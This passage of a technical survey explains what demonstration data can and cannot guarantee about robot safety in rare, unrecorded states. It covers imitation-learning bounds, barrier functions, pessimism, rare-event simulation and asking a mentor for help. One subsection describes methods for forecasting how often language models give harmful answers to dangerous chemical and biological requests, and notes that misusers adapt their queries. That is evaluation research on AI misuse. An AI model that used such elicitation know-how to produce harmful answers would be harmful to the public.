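The loss is largest at p = 1/(N + 1). It is small for much rarer events because the robot hardly ever meets them, and for much more common ones because the recordings almost certainly include them. For 1,000 demonstrations, the maximum is about 0.00018 × C, or 0.18 deliveries per trip when C, the loss from a fall, is 1,000 deliveries. For larger N, the maximum is close to 0.18 × C/N.

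| Demonstrations | Unavoidable loss per trip if the door opens on 1 trip in 10,000 | Unavoidable loss per trip at the worst frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.045 deliveries | 0.18 deliveries |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 30,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0061 |
| 100,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0018 |

Demonstrations don't show which action is safe in states the demonstrator avoids. Suppose the two buildings differ in which turn is safe at the edge when the door is closed. The demonstrator never goes there, so any number of recordings would be equally probable in both buildings. If the learned policy reaches the edge on a fraction g of its trips, its average loss in one of the buildings is at least g × C/2. For a robot that drifts there on 1 trip in 50, that loss is at least 10 deliveries per trip. More demonstrations can lower this bound only by making the robot better at staying in the middle of the corridor,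 which reduces g.

### What the recordings do guarantee

A simple upper bound complements this result. Assume that no trip can lose more than C, that the building behaves as it did during the recordings, and that the learner takes the demonstrator's action in every recorded state. Then

J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ C × (chance that a trip meets an unrecorded state)

To see why, imagine the robot and the demonstrator making the same trip with the same random events: the door opens at the same moment and the wheels slip in the same places. They behave identically until they reach an unrecorded state. If they never reach one, they earn the same return, and otherwise the robot loses at most C. Both have the same chance of reaching an unrecorded state, so the engineer can estimate it from the demonstrator's trips alone, as a missing mass.

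If the open door is the only state that might be missing, the bound averages p(1 − p)^N × C, or 0.09 deliveries per trip after 1,000 demonstrations. This is exactly twice the unavoidable loss, so a better method that uses only the recordings could at most halve the worst-case loss.

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) contains a similar split, with a separate term for the part of the target outside the source's support. The paper's algorithm relies on the assumption that this term is small. Missing-mass estimates can support such an assumption, but only for rare states.

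The upper bound also needs states that repeat exactly. Camera images don't, so for them the bound is simply C.

### Bounds in terms of the number of states

Rajaraman and colleagues turn the chance of meeting an unrecorded state into a formula. They assume S possible states and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The demonstrator may act differently in the same state at different steps, so the learner has to fill in a table with S × H entries. An entry that the demonstrator visits with probability p adds p(1 − p)^N to the average chance of meeting something unrecorded, and this is never more than 4/(9N). A trip can lose at most H, so for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state and step,

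average loss ≤ (4/9) × S × H² / N

One factor of H counts the steps at which an unrecorded state might come up, and the other is the most that can be lost over the rest of the trip. The log-loss bound of Foster and colleagues gives the same expression apart from constants and a factor of ln A. With A actions there are A^(S×H) such tables, and the logarithm of that number is S × H × ln A, which the bound multiplies by a return range of H and divides by N.

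For a demonstrator who acts partly at random, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound that is larger only by a factor of about ln N. Foster and colleagues found a slower 1/√N rate for such demonstrators. The rates differ because Rajaraman and colleagues average over data sets. Lucky and unlucky imitations of the demonstrator's random choices cancel out in that average, but an engineer with a single data set can't count on this.

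They also prove that no method can do better in general, using a family of worlds that extends the two-buildings argument to many states. In every state except a dead end, the demonstrator's action earns 1 and moves the robot to a new random state. Any other action sends it to the dead end, where it earns nothing for the rest of the trip. One of these states is common, and each of the others has a probability of 1/(N + 1) per step. The correct actions are independent random choices, so seeing the correct action in one state doesn't help the learner predict the correct action in another.

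In a problem with 100 rare states, two actions, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the robot has a 0.37% chance at any given step of being in a rare state that no demonstration reached at that step. The chance that this happens at least once in the first 50 steps is 17%. The robot then has to guess, and half the time it guesses wrong and loses at least 50 steps of reward, so the average loss is at least 4.2 out of 100. The upper bound for the same problem is 45. Both bounds scale the same way with the number of states, steps and demonstrations, but their constants could be improved.

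The trap example that Ross and Bagnell used for their quadratic bound is less general than the newer construction, which limits how well any learner can do with a given number of demonstrations. The trap example shows how much a learner with a given error rate can lose, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning solves it perfectly after one demonstration.

The same limit applies to DAgger, where the learner drives for N trips and can ask the demonstrator about every state it reaches. If the learner ignores the advice, it enters a state it can't leave and learns nothing more on that trip. It learns most by following the advice at every step, which produces ordinary demonstrations, so in the worst case DAgger can't improve on behavior cloning. This worst case requires almost every mistake to be irreversible and the learner to wait for rare states to come up by chance. An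 engineer can avoid that wait by setting up the rare states deliberately.

With a correct transition rule, a method from Rajaraman and colleagues reduces the upper bound on the loss to the order of S × H^1.5 / N. They also prove that even with this rule, the loss can't fall below the order of S × H / N. In the worlds they use for this proof, the robot stays in its starting state for the whole trip and only the demonstrator's action earns a reward, so knowing where actions lead doesn't help. The delivery robot's model was more useful in the earlier discussion of feature counts because a feature also marked the fall.

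The number of states matters in domain adaptation too. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target are related.

### Whether real buildings are adversarial

The proof holds even if the building is chosen at random rather than designed to defeat the robot. If a coin toss decides between building A and building B, every learner has an error rate of one half at the unrecorded edge, averaged over the two buildings. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound is also an average over random worlds.

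It is unrealistic to assume that the safe action follows no pattern. In most buildings, moving away from the drop is probably safe. If the engineer is justified in being 99% sure that it is safe in this one, the robot should move away, and the expected loss after 1,000 demonstrations falls from 0.045 to 0.0009 deliveries per trip. But the recordings can't justify that 99%. By the rule of three, the engineer would need evidence from about 300 comparable hazards in other buildings, all with the same safe response, as well as a reason to think that this building resembles them.

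A real door's frequency doesn't depend on the size of the data set, so after 100,000 demonstrations the unavoidable loss from this door is negligible. But a building with many hazards of different frequencies is likely to have some close to the worst frequency for any given N. Losses can also add up when no hazard is at the worst frequency. If 500 hazards each occur on 1 trip in 10,000, and the safe action at each is a separate coin toss, the unavoidable loss after 1,000 demonstrations is about 23 deliveries per trip.

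### Whether pretraining fills the gaps

Many robot policies now start from a large network pretrained on other data, which may include thousands of staircases. The two-buildings argument could then fail for staircases, because it assumes the learner has no other information. It would apply only to states missing from both the pretraining data and the demonstrations.

Zhao notes that broad pretraining makes many unfamiliar situations less exotic, but that the mixture of training data is usually opaque, so it is hard to say exactly which states it covers. To rely on pretraining at the stairs, an engineer would have to show that it lets the policy tell building A from building B. Pictures of staircases may teach a network to recognize a drop, but they do not show which command moves this robot away from it on this floor.

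The most direct evidence would come from testing the finished policy at edges it has never encountered, in a simulator or with the robot on a tether. About 300 independent tests without a fall would support a failure rate below 1% for edges like those in the test. Zhao warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, so the test should include edges unlike those common online.

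### Whether a loss of order C/N is acceptable

With 100,000 demonstrations and a fall that loses 1,000 deliveries, the unavoidable loss from one hazard is at most 0.0018 deliveries per trip. This is the least that a learner might lose, and many owners would accept it. An owner who wants a guarantee needs the upper bound, which includes every state that could be missing. For 500 hazards at the worst frequency, that bound is about 1.8 deliveries per trip, more than the robot earns.

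The owner also needs an upper bound on C, which ordinary demonstrations may not provide. For example, the recorded detours around the landing were about equally consistent with a loss of 1,000 deliveries per fall and a loss of a million. At a million, the unavoidable loss from a single hazard rises to 1.8 deliveries per trip.

Whether the average is acceptable also depends on how long the robots will be in use. Suppose a fleet shares one policy, learned from 1,000 demonstrations, and makes a million trips past a door that is open on about 1 trip in 1,000. If buildings A and B are equally likely, there is an 82% chance that the policy handles the open door correctly every time, and an 18% chance that it has the wrong action and a robot falls on each of the roughly 1,000 trips when the door is open. The expected number of falls is about 184, but a fleet is unlikely to have close to that number.

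## Assumptions that extend an offline bound to unseen states

The two-buildings argument applies to a learner that has no information about the edge of the stairs. An engineer who assumes something about the edge can rule out one of the buildings and obtain a guarantee. Researchers in several fields have worked out which guarantees follow from such assumptions. The recordings can sometimes contradict an assumption, but they can seldom confirm that it holds in the states they don't contain.

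### Smoothness

Suppose the robot's risk of falling changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant L. If s′ is a recorded state and s is an unseen one, then

risk(s) ≤ risk(s′) + L × distance(s, s′)

If risk changes by at most L = 0.05 per meter, then the risk one meter from a recorded spot with no risk is at most 5%. At 20 meters the bound reaches 100%, so it is uninformative from there on.

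The bound is often too weak long before that. A fall loses 1,000 deliveries, so allowing a 5% risk means allowing an expected loss of 50 deliveries per visit. The bound drops to one delivery only when the robot is within 2 centimeters of the recorded spot. Smoothness helps more in states that the robot seldom reaches. If the nearest recorded state is one meter from the edge with the door open, the bound limits the loss there to 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 deliveries per trip, compared with 0.1 for a policy that falls at every open door.

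A stair edge violates the premise because the risk jumps there. A wheel is safe one centimeter short of the drop but not one centimeter past it, so the true L is at least 50 per meter, a thousand times the assumed value. With the true L, the engineer can infer nothing from a recorded state about states more than 2 centimeters away.

Imprecise steering makes the jump in risk somewhat more gradual. If the robot's actual position differs from its measured position by a random error of about 10 centimeters, its average risk changes by at most about 0.04 per centimeter of measured position. Each recorded state then limits the risk at positions up to about 25 centimeters away.

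The engineer also has to choose how to measure the distance between states. The edge with the door closed and the edge with the door open are the same spot on the floor, so the distance between the two states depends entirely on how much weight the engineer gives to the door.

### Bounds on actions that nobody tried

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. As in domain adaptation, reweighting the recorded data can't help with actions that the first policy never took. The alternative is to fit a model to the recorded outcomes and trust its predictions for the untried actions.

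*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) avoids both problems by reporting a range instead of a single estimate, which economists call partial identification. Part of the new policy's value comes from actions the old policy sometimes took, and this part can be estimated from the data. The rest comes from actions the old policy never took. If every outcome lies between 0 and 1, each untried case adds between 0 and 1. The resulting limits on the policy's value are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, and they are usually wide.

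Smoothness narrows them. If the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance, every recorded case x′ puts a floor under an untried case x, and the highest floor applies:

lowest possible outcome at x = max over x′ of [ estimated outcome at x′ − L × distance(x, x′) ]

The ceiling works the same way. Untried cases can't tighten one another's bounds, because going from x′ to x through another untried case is never shorter than going directly. The computer therefore only has to compare each untried case with the recorded ones. Khan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the range converges to the narrowest one the assumption allows.

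A test of the method used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009. The simulated site showed every article to users likely to click and only the more promising articles to everyone else. The policies being evaluated showed every article to more of the users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits had no matching data. With L = 1, the method's ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. The fitted model on its own overestimated the new policies' click rates.

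L is hard to choose. Data can show that a value is too small, but it may take a lot of data. In a second experiment, on a yeast data set, L = 2 was consistent with the fitted model in nearly every sample of 5,000 cases but in only about 11% of samples of 10,000. Khan and colleagues also point out that outcomes may be much less smooth where there are no data. For example, data from a corridor in which nobody has fallen are consistent with L = 0. They therefore recommend working backward from the decision. One of the Yahoo policies, for instance, is certain to get a click rate of at least 4.5% if L is no more than 0.5, and people who know the site can judge whether that limit on L is plausible.

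The method needs much more data as the number of features grows. Halving the squared error of the estimated bounds takes about 11 times as much data with five features and about 2,000 times as much with 20. The method also assumes that the untried cases appear in the data, with only the action missing. If nobody recorded an open door, the engineer would have to supply how often one occurs as well.

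Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, apply smoothness to the policy itself. Suppose the demonstrator's action changes by at most L_D per unit of distance and the learner's by at most L_L. If the two differ by at most e in a recorded state, then at a distance d from it they differ by at most

e + (L_D + L_L) × d

Bounding this difference throughout a region also bounds instability and extra cost there. The theory assumes that demonstrations start at points chosen uniformly at random from the region, and that the cost is a smooth, bowl-shaped function. A demonstrator who keeps to the middle of the corridor violates the first assumption, and the staircase violates the second.

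### Barrier functions learned from safe demonstrations

Control engineers often define safety as staying inside a set of states. A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is positive inside the set, zero on its border and negative outside. In every state, some available action must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the border, h can't decrease, so a robot that always takes such an action never leaves the set. Suppose h is the distance to a line painted 20 centimeters before the stairs, and α(h) equals h per second. The robot may then approach the line at up to 1 meter per second from a meter away, but at no more than 10 centimeters per second from 10 centimeters away.

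Finding a valid h for a complicated machine is hard. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn one from safe demonstrations, assuming that the equations of motion are known. They impose three conditions on h:

- It is clearly positive at recorded states well inside the demonstrated region.
- It is clearly negative at points in a thin layer around that region. A computer generates these points, so nobody has to visit them.
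- At every recorded state, the demonstrator's own action satisfies the barrier condition with a margin of at least γ.

Smoothness then covers the gaps between the data points. If every state in the region is within ε of a recorded one, and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, the margin is at least γ − Lε everywhere. The barrier condition therefore holds throughout the region if

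ε ≤ γ / L

A similar calculation shows that h is negative throughout the surrounding layer.

Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions on an artificial system with two state variables. The spacing ε of the recorded states was 0.0167 and γ was 0.01, so L could be at most 0.6. They estimated L from the slope at each recorded state, and every check passed. The demonstrations included paths that started near the edge of the region and moved back toward the middle, which are particularly useful because the theory requires examples of how to move away from danger.

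The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Covering a region 100 times as wide as the spacing between samples takes about 10,000 samples in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Robey and colleagues' other test, in which two simulated aircraft had to avoid each other, had six state variables. They trained neural networks on recordings from an automatic controller and from people playing a video game. Both networks kept the aircraft apart from every starting position tested, all of which would otherwise have led to a collision. These simulated runs are good evidence that the method can work, but they don't check the theorem's conditions. For neural networks, Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound how fast the slope of h changes, other than sampling it after training.

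For the delivery robot, a barrier function would treat the landing as unsafe because no demonstration went there, which is right when the door is closed. When the door opens, it pushes the robot out of the certified region, and equations of motion that describe only the wheels do not include that push. A wet floor would invalidate the guarantee even inside the region, because the robot's actions would no longer have the effects that the equations predict.

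Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, start from a demonstrator that already has a barrier function and train a neural network to copy it from camera images. The demonstrator is a program with a safety margin for disturbances, and the proof treats the network's errors as a disturbance. Let M be the network's largest error at the recorded states, L the most its action changes per unit of distance, and r a distance that depends on how densely the data cover the border of the safe set. If α(h) = h, the robot stays where

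h ≥ −(L × r + M)² / (2φ)

where φ measures the demonstrator's margin. With L = 2, r = 0.1, M = 0.1 and φ = 1, h can fall to −0.045. If h is in meters, the robot could cross the line by 4.5 centimeters, which is harmless when the line is 20 centimeters from the stairs.

The result holds even though cloning errors compound, because the network only has to be accurate near the border to keep the robot from leaving. But the demonstrations have to cover the whole border, where a careful human driver would rarely go. Cosner and colleagues demonstrated the approach in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a car on a track.

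### A correct transition rule

Knowing the transition rule lowers Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for S states from the order of S × H² / N to S × H^1.5 / N. For trips of 100 steps, this makes the bound ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

The method splits the demonstrations in half. The learner copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in the first half. Because the transition rule is known, the learner can calculate exactly where the demonstrator goes on trajectories that stay within those states. It uses the second half to estimate where the demonstrator goes on the remaining trajectories, then looks for a policy that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the demonstrator does.

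The remaining trips make up roughly S × H / N of the total. Behavior cloning may lose everything on each of them, but the new method loses only as much as the error in its estimate. An estimate from N trips of how a small probability m is divided among S states typically has a total error of about √(S × m / N). With m = S × H / N, the error is about S × √H / N at each step, or S × H^1.5 / N over the whole trip.

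Knowing the transition rule is not enough to infer what the demonstrator would do in a state that neither half contains. Suppose the robot's model correctly includes a door that opens on 1 trip in 10,000, but the door was closed in every recording. The estimate then contains no trips past an open door. Compared with the estimate, a robot that handles the open door safely is back in the corridor slightly more often, and one that falls is at the foot of the stairs slightly more often. The mismatch is 0.0001 per step in both cases, so the method does not favor the safe action.

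The robot knows in this case which action leads down the stairs, but someone still has to tell it that falls are bad.

### Penalizing poorly covered states

An engineer without a correct model may still have plenty of other recordings, perhaps from an older, clumsier robot. These are poor examples to imitate, but they show what happens after actions the demonstrator never took. In 2021, Jonathan Chang, Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues introduced MILO (model-based imitation learning from offline data), which uses these recordings alongside the demonstrations.

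MILO first fits a model of the transitions to the broader recordings. It then searches for a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions as the demonstrator when run in the model. The search might exploit errors in the model, such as a safe path across the landing that doesn't exist, so MILO adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. In practice, it trains several models and makes the penalty larger where their predictions disagree. Researchers call this approach pessimism.

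The reasoning is easiest to follow if the reward is known. Let Ĵ(π) be the return that the model predicts for policy π after subtracting the penalties. If the penalties are at least as large as the harm that the model's errors can do, Ĵ(π) is never higher than the true return. The learner picks the policy with the highest Ĵ, so

J(π_L) ≥ Ĵ(π_L) ≥ Ĵ(π_D)

The demonstrator's predicted return, Ĵ(π_D), is too low by at most a multiple of the average penalty on the demonstrator's trips. The broader recordings therefore need to cover only the states and actions on the demonstrator's route, not the whole building. MILO extends this result to unknown rewards, with an additional error that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. In simulated walking and running tasks, it successfully imitated the demonstrator from very few demonstrations, using broader recordings from policies that earned less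 than half the demonstrator's return. Behavior cloning failed with the same demonstrations.

Syed and Schapire's "dead state" was an early version of the same idea. It works well when the robot can avoid unseen states. If no recording covers the landing, a pessimistic robot stays in the corridor, and its guarantee doesn't depend on what the landing is like.

The penalties fail when a door is open because the robot cannot stay away from the edge. If neither data set contains an open door, every action at the edge is equally unfamiliar and gets a similar penalty, so the penalties do not help the robot choose. The guarantee does not help either, because the demonstrator also passes the edge on 1 trip in 10,000, and a penalty large enough to cover a fall there adds at least 0.1 deliveries per trip to the loss the guarantee allows.

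Broader recordings can still help with the open door if there are many of them. An older robot that has made 30,000 trips has probably met about three open doors, and its logs record what its actions led to, even if it fell.

The method also assumes that the models will make different predictions where they are wrong. Several networks trained on data from the same dry floor may all confidently predict that the wheels will grip on a wet one.

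### Certifying the training data

Large collections of recordings often include unsafe trips, and an engineer may want to train only on the safe ones. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) gives a guarantee about such a selection without assuming anything about the distribution of the data.

In their method, a labeler first compares short clips in pairs and marks the safer one in each pair. A network trained on these comparisons scores every trip in the collection. The labeler then examines 200 trips drawn at random and records whether each trip's total cost exceeded the safety budget. The software takes the 15% of trips with the best scores and tests whether more than a fraction α of them could be unsafe. If it can rule this out, it tries slightly larger selections until a test fails. If the first test fails, it issues no certificate.

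The method has at most a δ chance of certifying a selection in which more than a fraction α of the trips are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming use α = 25% and δ = 10%, and 200 labels don't allow much stricter limits. About 30 of the labeled trips fall in the top 15%. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, 30 labels would include four or fewer unsafe trips about 10% of the time, so the method can certify a selection with up to about four unsafe labeled trips. With α = 5%, even 30 safe labels would not be enough, because a selection that was 5% unsafe would produce them 21% of the time. Consistent with this, no task in the experiments received a certificate at 5%. Certifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 23,000 labels within the selection, all of them safe.

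The certificate applies only to the training data and doesn't guarantee that the policy trained on them is safe. The method issued a certificate for four of 15 simulated driving and movement tasks. Its policies stayed within the safety budget on 12 of the 15, including many without a certificate. On one task, a simulated swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trips were unsafe, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20.

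Selection can still help. Haroon and Fleming retrained a stronger learning method on certified selections, and it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. When trained on the full data, the same method had exceeded the budget by nearly half on two of the four tasks.

The 10% limit applies to the chance that the method issues a wrong certificate, not to the share of issued certificates that are wrong. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated trials, and every one of those certificates was wrong.

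This approach gives no protection against dangerous states that are missing from the data. If the delivery robot's recordings consist of 10,000 safe trips past a closed door, every label is "safe" and the selection easily passes certification. A robot running a policy trained on that selection may still fall at every open door.

### Simulating rare events

With a simulator, an engineer can test a finished policy at an open door without risking a robot. Running ordinary trips is inefficient, because estimating a probability p with a relative error of about e takes roughly 1/(p × e²) simulated trips. For a robot that falls at one open door in ten, the probability of a fall on a given trip is 1 in 100,000, and estimating it with a relative error of 14% takes about five million trips.

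Importance sampling makes the rare event common and corrects for it afterward. Suppose the door is open on 500 of 1,000 simulated trips, and the robot falls on 50 of those 500. Each fall has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, because open doors are 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in the building. The estimated chance of a fall is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, and the error is again about 14%.

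*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding the conditions that are dangerous for a self-driving car. The method simulates a batch of highway trips and picks out the most dangerous, where the car came closest in time to a collision. It then makes the conditions that produced those trips more likely in the next batch, and repeats. It can treat the car's software as a black box. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary simulation, and was 10 to 300 times as fast per processor as testing on real roads.

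O'Kelly and colleagues state that the estimated probability is meaningful only if one can estimate how traffic normally behaves. They estimated this by training simulated drivers on videos of real highways, using generative adversarial imitation learning. The test of a driving policy therefore depends on other policies learned from demonstrations, which can have the same gaps. If the videos show no wrong-way drivers, the simulator may make them far too rare or leave them out.

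For the robot, an incorrect frequency in the simulator is a milder problem than a missing condition. If a worn spring leaves the real door open on 1 trip in 100, the estimate is too low by a factor of 100, but the engineer can correct it by changing one number. If the simulated floor is always dry, however, no amount of sampling will produce a fall on a wet one.

### Extrapolating the tail

If there is no simulator for the rare event, an engineer can try to predict it from less extreme cases, much as hydrologists estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of records. This works if the tail of the distribution is regular, meaning that the most extreme cases continue the pattern of the moderately extreme ones.

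Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this to chatbots. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to people who will send it billions. Even if the model behaves well on every test query, each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. The developer can measure it by sampling many answers to the query, or by computing the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

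Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n the logarithm of Q(n) follows a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−b)

The method estimates b and c from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The logarithm shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is as follows:

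| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, the smallest of which was 100 queries, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, was too low 72% of the time.

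The forecast is impressive for behavior that never appeared in testing, but it can be off by a factor of ten, so it is not a bound. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but people trying to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) directly estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular word or word fragment next, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method splits the rare event into stages. Each stage keeps the samples that came closest to producing the event, then copies and varies them for the next stage, which has a higher threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

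The method samples patterns of activity inside the network rather than texts. It draws them from a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to real activity, so it depends on how well that distribution describes the tail. On models with one to four layers, it was generally less biased than the best earlier method, which tended to overestimate the rarest events. The earlier method scored better under rules that heavily penalize underestimates, and a safety engineer might prefer it for that reason.

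Even checking such estimates is difficult. The true probabilities came from more than four billion random inputs, and a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in a sample that size. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certification. They also describe a related 2026 method by Angell and colleagues, which uses a modified model that produces harmful answers more often and then reweights those answers, much as in the driving simulations.

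The delivery robot shows how a regular tail can mislead. Suppose the robot comes within 60 centimeters of the stairs on 1 trip in 100 and within 50 centimeters on 1 trip in 1,000. If every further 10 centimeters were also ten times rarer, it would reach the edge on 1 trip in 100 million. But the open door puts it there on 1 trip in 10,000. The near misses came from steering errors, so they contain no information about the open door. A sample of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of including no open door, so the fit would probably look fine.

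### Which assumptions the data can check

| Assumption | Guarantee | Can the data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk changes by at most L per unit of distance | A limit on the risk near recorded states | They can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough in unseen states |
| Known equations of motion, dense safe demonstrations and a smooth barrier function | The robot stays inside the certified region | Density, yes; the equations, only where there are recordings; smoothness is a property of the learned function, which is hard to bound for neural networks |
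| Correct transition rule | Average loss of the order of S × H^1.5 / N instead of S × H² / N | Only for recorded states and actions |
| Broader recordings cover the demonstrator's route, and penalties exceed the model's errors | A loss limited by the average penalty on the demonstrator's trips | Coverage of recorded trips, yes; the size of the penalties, only where there are recordings |
| Labeled trips are a random sample of the collection | At most a δ chance of certifying a selection that is more than α unsafe | The engineer can ensure it by drawing the sample at random |
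| The simulator has the right hazards, physics and frequencies | An estimate of the accident probability | Only for situations that occur in real data |
| The tail is regular and conditions do not change | A forecast of cases more extreme than any in the sample | The fit within the sample, yes; its continuation, no |

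## Asking for help in unfamiliar states after deployment

Every offline bound that covers the edge of the stairs assumes something about what is safe there. A robot that can contact a person while it works could ask instead. It would then only have to recognize that the state is unfamiliar, which may be easier than knowing what to do. Unlike DAgger, which asks a person for labels during training and often after the robot has acted, a deployed robot would ask before it acts, and it may get only one attempt.

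### A model in which one mistake can be final

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent can ask for help from a mentor, which may be a person or a system. In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action for that input and takes it. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one.

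The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product

μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T)

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's product on the same inputs. The agent never observes a payoff, so a robot that gets past the stairs doesn't find out whether its chance of falling was zero or one in ten.

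Most theory of online learning, in which an agent improves while it operates, requires only that average regret per round approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. This requirement is too weak when a single failure cannot be undone. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe for three levels of risk per round.

| Risk per round | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
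| 1/√T | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1/T | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The risk per round tends to zero in every row, but the total risk tends to zero only in the last. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to tend to zero. This requirement compares deployments of different planned lengths, since the total can't shrink during a single deployment. An engineer who plans a longer deployment has to make the agent more careful from the first round.

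### Why access to a mentor is not enough

An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor, but it saves the mentor no work. Plaut and colleagues also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to tend to zero. They prove that in general this conflicts with safety. For any algorithm that asks this rarely, there are environments in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the agent's chance of causing one tends to 100%.

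Their construction repeats the two-buildings argument many times. Suppose the input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's borders to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss determines which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

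An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. These risks add up to about 11 over all the wrong guesses, so the agent has a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least 61% of the time.

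### When asking works

Plaut and colleagues escape this result with two assumptions. They call one of them local generalization:

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Copying the mentor's answer from a similar input then adds little risk. As in the smoothness-based offline bounds, L limits how quickly the risk can change, but here the algorithm doesn't need L as an input.

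The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of how learnable a class is is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the worst sequence of inputs can force on the best learner. If it is finite, the inputs may come in any order, even one chosen to cause trouble. Another measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are partly random and never too likely to fall in any one small region. Rules of the form "turn left if the stairs are closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

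The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight, initially equal, and keeps a list of the mentor's answers in unfamiliar situations. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor whatever the input is, and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws one candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and looks up that candidate's action.
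3. If the list contains a nearby input for which the mentor chose the same action, the agent takes it.
4. If not, the agent asks, follows the answer and adds it to the list.

The agent can act while the candidates disagree, so it will sometimes act differently from the mentor. The random questions limit how often this happens, and the distance check limits the harm each time. If "nearby" means within a distance r, each mistake adds at most L × r to the risk. The proof multiplies this bound by the number of mistakes and shows that, with r chosen to suit T, the product tends to zero. It also shows that the share of rounds with a question tends to zero.

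This argument requires local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, no algorithm could succeed while asking few questions, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

### Irreversible transitions

A robot also has to deliver parcels, and its actions determine which states it reaches next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which nobody resets the agent and it may enter a state it can never leave.

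Without help, the problem is hopeless because, as in the two-buildings argument, the agent can't tell which action leads to lasting high reward and which to lasting low reward. Some earlier theories avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reaches. By that standard, a robot at the foot of the stairs has no regret, since no policy could do better from there. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards the mentor and the agent get when each runs from the same starting state.

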